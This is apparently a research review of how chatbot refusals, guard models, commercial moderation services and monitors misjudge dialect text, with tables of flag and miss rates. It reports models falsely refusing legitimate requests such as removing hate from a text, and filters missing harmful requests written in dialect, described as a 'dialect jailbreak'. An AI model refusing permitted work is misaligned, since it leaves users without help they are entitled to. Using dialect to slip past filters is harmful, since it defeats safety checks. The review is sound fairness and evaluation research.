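People seem to write less carefully to machines. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages that customers sent to human service agents with messages sent to a chatbot. The messages to humans scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness. If people stop polishing their grammar, more dialect could appear in their messages. But a language model gave the scores and may have marked down both dialect grammar and hasty typing, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

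Zhang and Yu also tested whether more varied training data helps a model work out what a customer wants from such messages. They had a language model rewrite messages that customers had sent to human agents in two styles, one terse and one very formal. Training on the originals and both rewrites together improved accuracy on real chatbot messages by 2.9% compared with training on the originals alone. Training only on the terse versions lowered it by 2.6%, even though real chatbot messages tend to be terse. Variety seems to have helped more than imitating the expected style, although the mixed set was also larger. Rewriting the incoming messages in a more formal style lowered accuracy by 1.9%, so translating prompts into standard English before screening them may not solve the dialect problem.

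Users may also change their style during a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that people in WildChat adapted to the chatbot's style about as much as they adapt to another person's. Because chatbots mostly answer in standard language, later messages might contain less dialect than the first. Blevins's measure can't confirm this. It tracks general style, including small words such as "the" and "of", and Kou and colleagues found that measures based on such words hardly differ between dialects.

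Chatbots' replies contain very little AAE. Kou and colleagues sent five commercial chatbots the same requests in a dialect and in standard English, and measured how much of the difference carried over to the replies. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all), AAE scored at most 0.009, while Nigerian Pidgin scored between 0.12 and 0.50. A classifier that screens replies will rarely process AAE unless a user asks the chatbot to write in it, so misflagging of AAE should mostly affect prompts. For speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, both prompts and replies could be misflagged.

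For most other varieties, there isn't even a rough count of how often they appear in chatbot conversations. The Singlish detectors flagged 0.04% of the WildChat messages, and the panel rejected all five of the hits it checked. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) suggests that the same Arabic speaker might use Standard Arabic, a local dialect, and English or French for different purposes, and calls for research into which varieties people choose. For example, somebody might ask for help with a contract in Standard Arabic but describe a family quarrel in Moroccan Arabic. The dialect would then appear mostly in personal, emotional conversations, where a misflag may do more harm.

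Even if only 0.12% of prompts contain a detectable feature of AAE, a service that handles a million prompts a day would receive about 1,200 such prompts. Their rarity mainly makes errors harder to measure. A dataset the size of ToxicChat would contain about 12 of them. Researchers would have to search about 1.9 million prompts to collect the 2,300 legitimate messages needed to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%.

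## Do chatbot safety systems misread dialect?

Chatbot safety systems do misread dialect, but in different ways. Some filters flag more harmless messages in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, and others miss more of the harmful ones. In a large test of one chatbot's own refusals, AAE made hardly any difference. Most of these results come from dialect text that programs or researchers wrote, so they don't show how often real dialect speakers are denied a legitimate answer.

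### When the chatbot itself refuses

A chatbot trained to avoid certain topics can refuse a request without a separate guard model. Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether refusals depend on who the user seems to be in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two openly available models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each.

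They sent every sentence with six versions of the request. In three versions, the user claimed to be a male sales executive who was Black, white or Singaporean. Two others gave no personal details but used AAE or Singapore English. The control used standard English and gave no personal details. This produced more than 24,000 responses. Qwen never refused, so the table covers only Gemma, which received 2,201 sentences in each version.

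| Version of the request | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| User says he is white | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singapore English | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

In a hard refusal, the model's reply is that it can't or won't answer. In a soft refusal, the reply is a request for more information instead of an answer. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard.

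The paper's main finding, a "dialect jailbreak" in which writing in dialect reduces refusals to nearly zero, compares dialect with a stated identity. The effect of dialect alone is its difference from the standard English control. Gemma refused AAE slightly more often than the control (119 times against 100), a difference small enough to be chance, and only Singapore English had clearly fewer refusals. Much of the apparent benefit of dialect therefore comes from leaving out a personal profile. The statistical analysis hides this because it groups the control with the two dialects as "implicit".

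The soft refusals also probably had little to do with safety. When a prompt contains only half a sentence, a request for the rest may be a reasonable response. Haq and Saldías count this as a refusal because the user doesn't get an answer, and they point out that 706 of the sentences got an answer in some versions and a refusal in others. The version clearly mattered, but the reason could be difficulty interpreting the text instead of a safety concern. Adding a personal profile more than quadrupled refusals even for the white user. Changing "white" to "Black" added another 8.2 percentage points. Because the two requests differ by a single word, this is the study's best evidence of unequal treatment, but it concerns stated race, not dialect.

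The study used one wording for each dialect, and only in the instruction. The Wikipedia sentences stayed in standard English. The thousands of responses therefore cover many topics but only one sample of AAE. Wording can strongly affect how often models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several models refused more often when the instructions didn't force them to answer. Under these looser instructions, refusal rates on a task about judging offensiveness reached 54.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 74.3% for a Llama 2 model. The low figure for Singapore English could also come from one phrase that made the task clearer.

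*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found only a small gap in refusals when it asked models to judge people from their tweets. A small Llama 3.1 model refused for 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the standard English ones. Training meant to make its judgements fairer cut these rates to 5.5% and 2.9%, after which refusals were almost twice as common for AAE. The other two models almost never refused. Llama's refusals usually cited the profiling of individuals, which is a sensible reason to refuse, so the gap is weak evidence that it misread the dialect.

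A refusal is more clearly a mistake when the user has asked for help removing hate from a text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on this task. On the 2017 Twitter dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, the models refused between 2.7% and 16.9% of requests. On HateXplain, Mixtral refused 32.5% and several others about 20% or more. The researchers suspect that the names of ethnic, religious and other groups, which are more common in HateXplain, trigger refusals. The 2017 dataset contains a disproportionate amount of AAE, so its lower refusal rates are consistent with group names causing more refusals than dialect does, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

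### Guard models and harmless look-alikes

Guard models make far more mistakes on harmless sentences that researchers chose because they resemble hate speech. HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, contains many such sentences. It pairs the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" with the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights." A classifier that relies only on the word "queer" must get one of them wrong. A later version adds ten languages, with sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or checked.

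Sabadin and colleagues used these suites to test five open systems in eleven languages. Three were guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard). The harmless sentences included counterspeech, denials of hateful claims, friendly swearing and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The hateful sentences were all implicit, with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Each cell gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful sentences missed.

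| Guard model | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smaller | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the counterspeech and 52% of the reclaimed slurs. A user who quotes an insult to reject it, or who uses a reclaimed slur among friends, could therefore be flagged in the same way as someone writing hate speech.

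In English, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard differ mainly in how readily they flag. PolyGuard scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one 87% of the time, compared with 84% for Qwen3Guard. But given 1,000 sentences of each kind, PolyGuard at its tested threshold would misflag 345 more harmless sentences than Qwen3Guard and catch 79 more hateful ones. A developer who compared them only on missed hate would therefore choose the model that misflags more harmless sentences.

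Larger models helped in most languages, but they didn't always help the speakers whom the systems served worst. Averaged over nine of the languages, this ranking score rose from 65% for the smaller Qwen3Guard to 81% for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 54%, barely better than guessing. Individual native speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the hateful and harmless Arabic sentences and 92% across the Hindi ones, so the sentences themselves don't explain the low scores.

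The test sentences were deliberately difficult, and the guard models were also used outside their intended task. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the suites test them on bare statements such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The suites also don't sample dialects, so the results can't show whether AAE speakers are misflagged more often than other English speakers.

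All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and they argue for the kind of approach the company sells. However, they didn't test any of its products, and they released their code and the result for every sentence so others can check the figures.

### Commercial moderation services

Many developers buy moderation as a service instead of running a guard model. *Lost in Moderation* tested five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. The table shows the results for two of its four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

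| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The same service can have a low false-positive rate on one dataset and a high rate on another. HateXplain consists of short posts, many of which name a group, and all five services tended to treat such names as signs of hate. Civil Comments has longer texts, and Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published it, which may explain Perspective's low false-positive rate there.

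The researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts and recorded the likely cause of each error, using estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Dialect was the main cause of 1% to 7% of wrong flags, depending on the service. Counterspeech was the main cause of 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs of up to 10%. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags and 15% of OpenAI's.

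These figures are shares of the errors, not false-positive rates, so dialect's small share doesn't show that it is a minor problem. If 7% of a service's wrong flags are on dialect texts and 7% of all harmless texts are in dialect, the service misflags dialect at the same rate as other harmless texts. If only 2% of harmless texts are in dialect, it misflags them three and a half times as often as the average harmless text. The researchers classified only errors, so the figures fit either case. The categories also overlap, because an AAE post containing a reclaimed slur could count under either heading.

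OpenAI's service matters most for chatbots because, according to the paper, it also filtered hate speech for ChatGPT. Its documentation had little advice for developers on choosing a threshold or on the service's common errors. A small company that added the service to a chatbot would have had to find the weaknesses with dialect on its own, probably from users' complaints.

### More flags or worse judgement?

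A filter that flags more harmless AAE may be more sensitive to all AAE, which a higher threshold can correct, or it may be worse at telling harmless AAE from harmful AAE. Kim and colleagues tested image-request filters on both harmless and harmful requests rewritten in each dialect, which helps distinguish these faults. Each cell gives the share of harmless requests flagged, then the share of harmful requests caught.

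| Version of the requests | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% / 71.6% | 3.8% / 37.3% | 0.2% / 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% / 88.1% | 8.1% / 52.4% | 0.1% / 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% / 76.1% | 2.8% / 45.2% | 0.2% / 28.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% / 73.2% | 6.5% / 41.7% | 0.2% / 25.4% |

With AAE, NSFW-T flagged about 17 percentage points more of the harmless requests and about 16 points more of the harmful ones, roughly as if its threshold had been lowered. With Chicano English, it flagged 28 points more of the harmless requests but only 4.5 points more of the harmful ones, so it was much worse at telling them apart. Raising the threshold enough to protect Chicano English speakers from misflags would let through many more harmful requests.

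LatentGuard, another open filter, more than doubled its false-positive rate for AAE. The concern here is the extra harmless requests it blocked. It also caught more of the harmful AAE requests, which the paper describes as over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to catch those.

OpenAI's service had a lower detection rate in every dialect shown. Part of the drop was due to unfamiliar text in general. Random typing errors lowered the detection rate by 1.2 points when they made the text as different from standard English as AAE is. When they matched the distance of Jamaican English, the rate fell by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for Jamaican English itself. Detection also fell in regional varieties of other languages, from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian and from 27.7% in Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, while false-positive rates hardly changed.

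In the same study, the researchers retrained NSFW-T's underlying model with different amounts of dialect in the training set. With standard English alone, its false-positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect requests made up 0.5% of the training set, the gap fell to 5.2 points, though it varied widely between training runs. At 1%, it was 0.1 points. The training set had roughly 4,150 requests, so about 40 in dialect, spread over five dialects, were enough to nearly remove the gap.

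Correcting real misflags would probably take more examples. The harmless requests came from captions of ordinary photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the two kinds were easy to tell apart, and the retrained filter classified almost all of them correctly. Forty examples may be enough to teach a model that "da window" is harmless, but they are unlikely to teach it every friendly use of a slur.

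### Tests on dialect that people actually wrote

The largest sample of real AAE run through a commercial model's safety filter was a by-product of building a dataset. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a Gemini model to translate 17,495 tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues into standard English. The model's safety filter blocked 10 of the attempts, or 0.06%.

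Ten blocks is a reassuringly low number, since the tweets were informal and many in that collection contain swearing. Even if all ten were mistakes, the filter would have misflagged very few people. But a filter that blocks so little may also miss abuse, and nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. Translating a tweet is also a different task from replying to its author. Finally, ten blocks are too few to compare AAE with standard English.

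RabakBench, the Singlish benchmark by Chua and colleagues, is closer to a proper test of guard models. Nearly four-fifths of its 1,341 texts come from local web forums, and the researchers reworded some of them as requests to a chatbot. They had language models write the rest to fool moderation systems, and a person removed any of these that didn't match local usage.

Only about 314 of the texts are safe, enough to estimate a rough false-positive rate but too few to detect small differences between systems. If a system misflagged 10% of them, the margin of error would be a little over three percentage points either way. The texts are public, so anyone could calculate a system's false-positive rate. That rate would overstate everyday misflagging, since some of the safe texts were included because an earlier system had misflagged them. Showing whether Singlish was the cause would also require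 a matching set of texts in standard English.

Two other projects test guard models on local material. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, using scenarios from the countries where they are spoken, and compares each model's results in those languages with its results on English translations. *TWGuard* (2026) focuses on Taiwan because moderation may depend on local usage as well as language. *AfriGuard*'s comparison could show whether a guard model performs worse in Hausa than in English, for example, but not whether it misflags a Nigerian who writes to a chatbot in Nigerian English.

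### How bias could enter before there is a guard model

Developers usually build a guard model on top of a general language model, so it may inherit biases from earlier training. One possible source is the reward model, which scores replies during training so that the chatbot learns to produce ones that score well. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts on average and often gave higher scores to standard English. A chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid AAE in its replies.

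That fits the main finding of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, that all six open models tested were more likely to continue a text in standard English than in AAE, even when the text began in AAE. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers of the switch to standard English.

A third result comes closer to showing that a model treats AAE as harmful, which neither of the first two shows. When the six models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, they gave the AAE original and its standard English translation different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Imperfect translation explains some of this, so the researchers also ran the comparison on only those tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, and whose retranslated version native speakers found natural. For Gemma 3, agreement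 between the AAE and standard English labels rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%. A guard model built on such a model could misclassify a neutral AAE message as angry, although these figures don't show in which direction the labels changed.

The other likely source is the filters that remove low-quality or toxic documents from training text, since Deas and colleagues (2025) found that they discard AAE disproportionately. A toxicity filter that is too sensitive to reclaimed slurs would discard many of their friendly uses, leaving the language model with fewer of the examples that a guard model later needs to recognise such uses as harmless.

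Adding labelled dialect examples at the end may not fully undo this, just as deleting labelled comments didn't remove the bias from Ghosh and colleagues' classifier. To measure the effect on guard models, researchers could train two language models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, turn each into a guard model using the same labelled examples, and compare their errors on AAE.

### Errors in deployed monitoring

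Outsiders can test open guard models and commercial services by sending them any text they like. They can't do this with the monitors that AI companies run on users' conversations, so they can't measure the error rates by dialect that are missing from the companies' own documents.

Even a fair test of a monitor's classifier would cover only the first step, because human review can widen or narrow the gap between dialects. In an invented example, a classifier misflags 10 of every 100,000 harmless messages in standard English and 20 of every 100,000 in another dialect. Human reviewers then clear 90% of the misflagged standard English messages but only 60% of the others, because they know the dialect less well. One user in the first group and eight in the second would be wrongly penalized, so a twofold gap in misflagging would become an eightfold gap in wrongful penalties. The gap could shrink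 instead if reviewers judged the dialect more accurately than the classifier.

The harm from each error also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Users can often reword a request that was mistakenly refused, but a mistaken ban may cut off access to their past work. If a monitor misses a threat because it's in Jamaican English, another person may get hurt, and if it misses a message about suicide, the writer may not be offered help. Most of the tests described here cover hate speech or unsafe images, so they provide little evidence about how monitors handle threats or messages about suicide.

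To measure both errors, a company would have to draw a random sample of conversations in a dialect, including ones its classifier never flagged. Speakers of the dialect would label the conversations without seeing the classifier's decisions, and the company would then follow each misflag through review and appeal. The labelers would have to read private conversations that had raised no concern. Volunteers could donate their conversations instead, which would be less intrusive, but they might leave out the quarrels, jokes and confessions that a monitor is most likely to misread.
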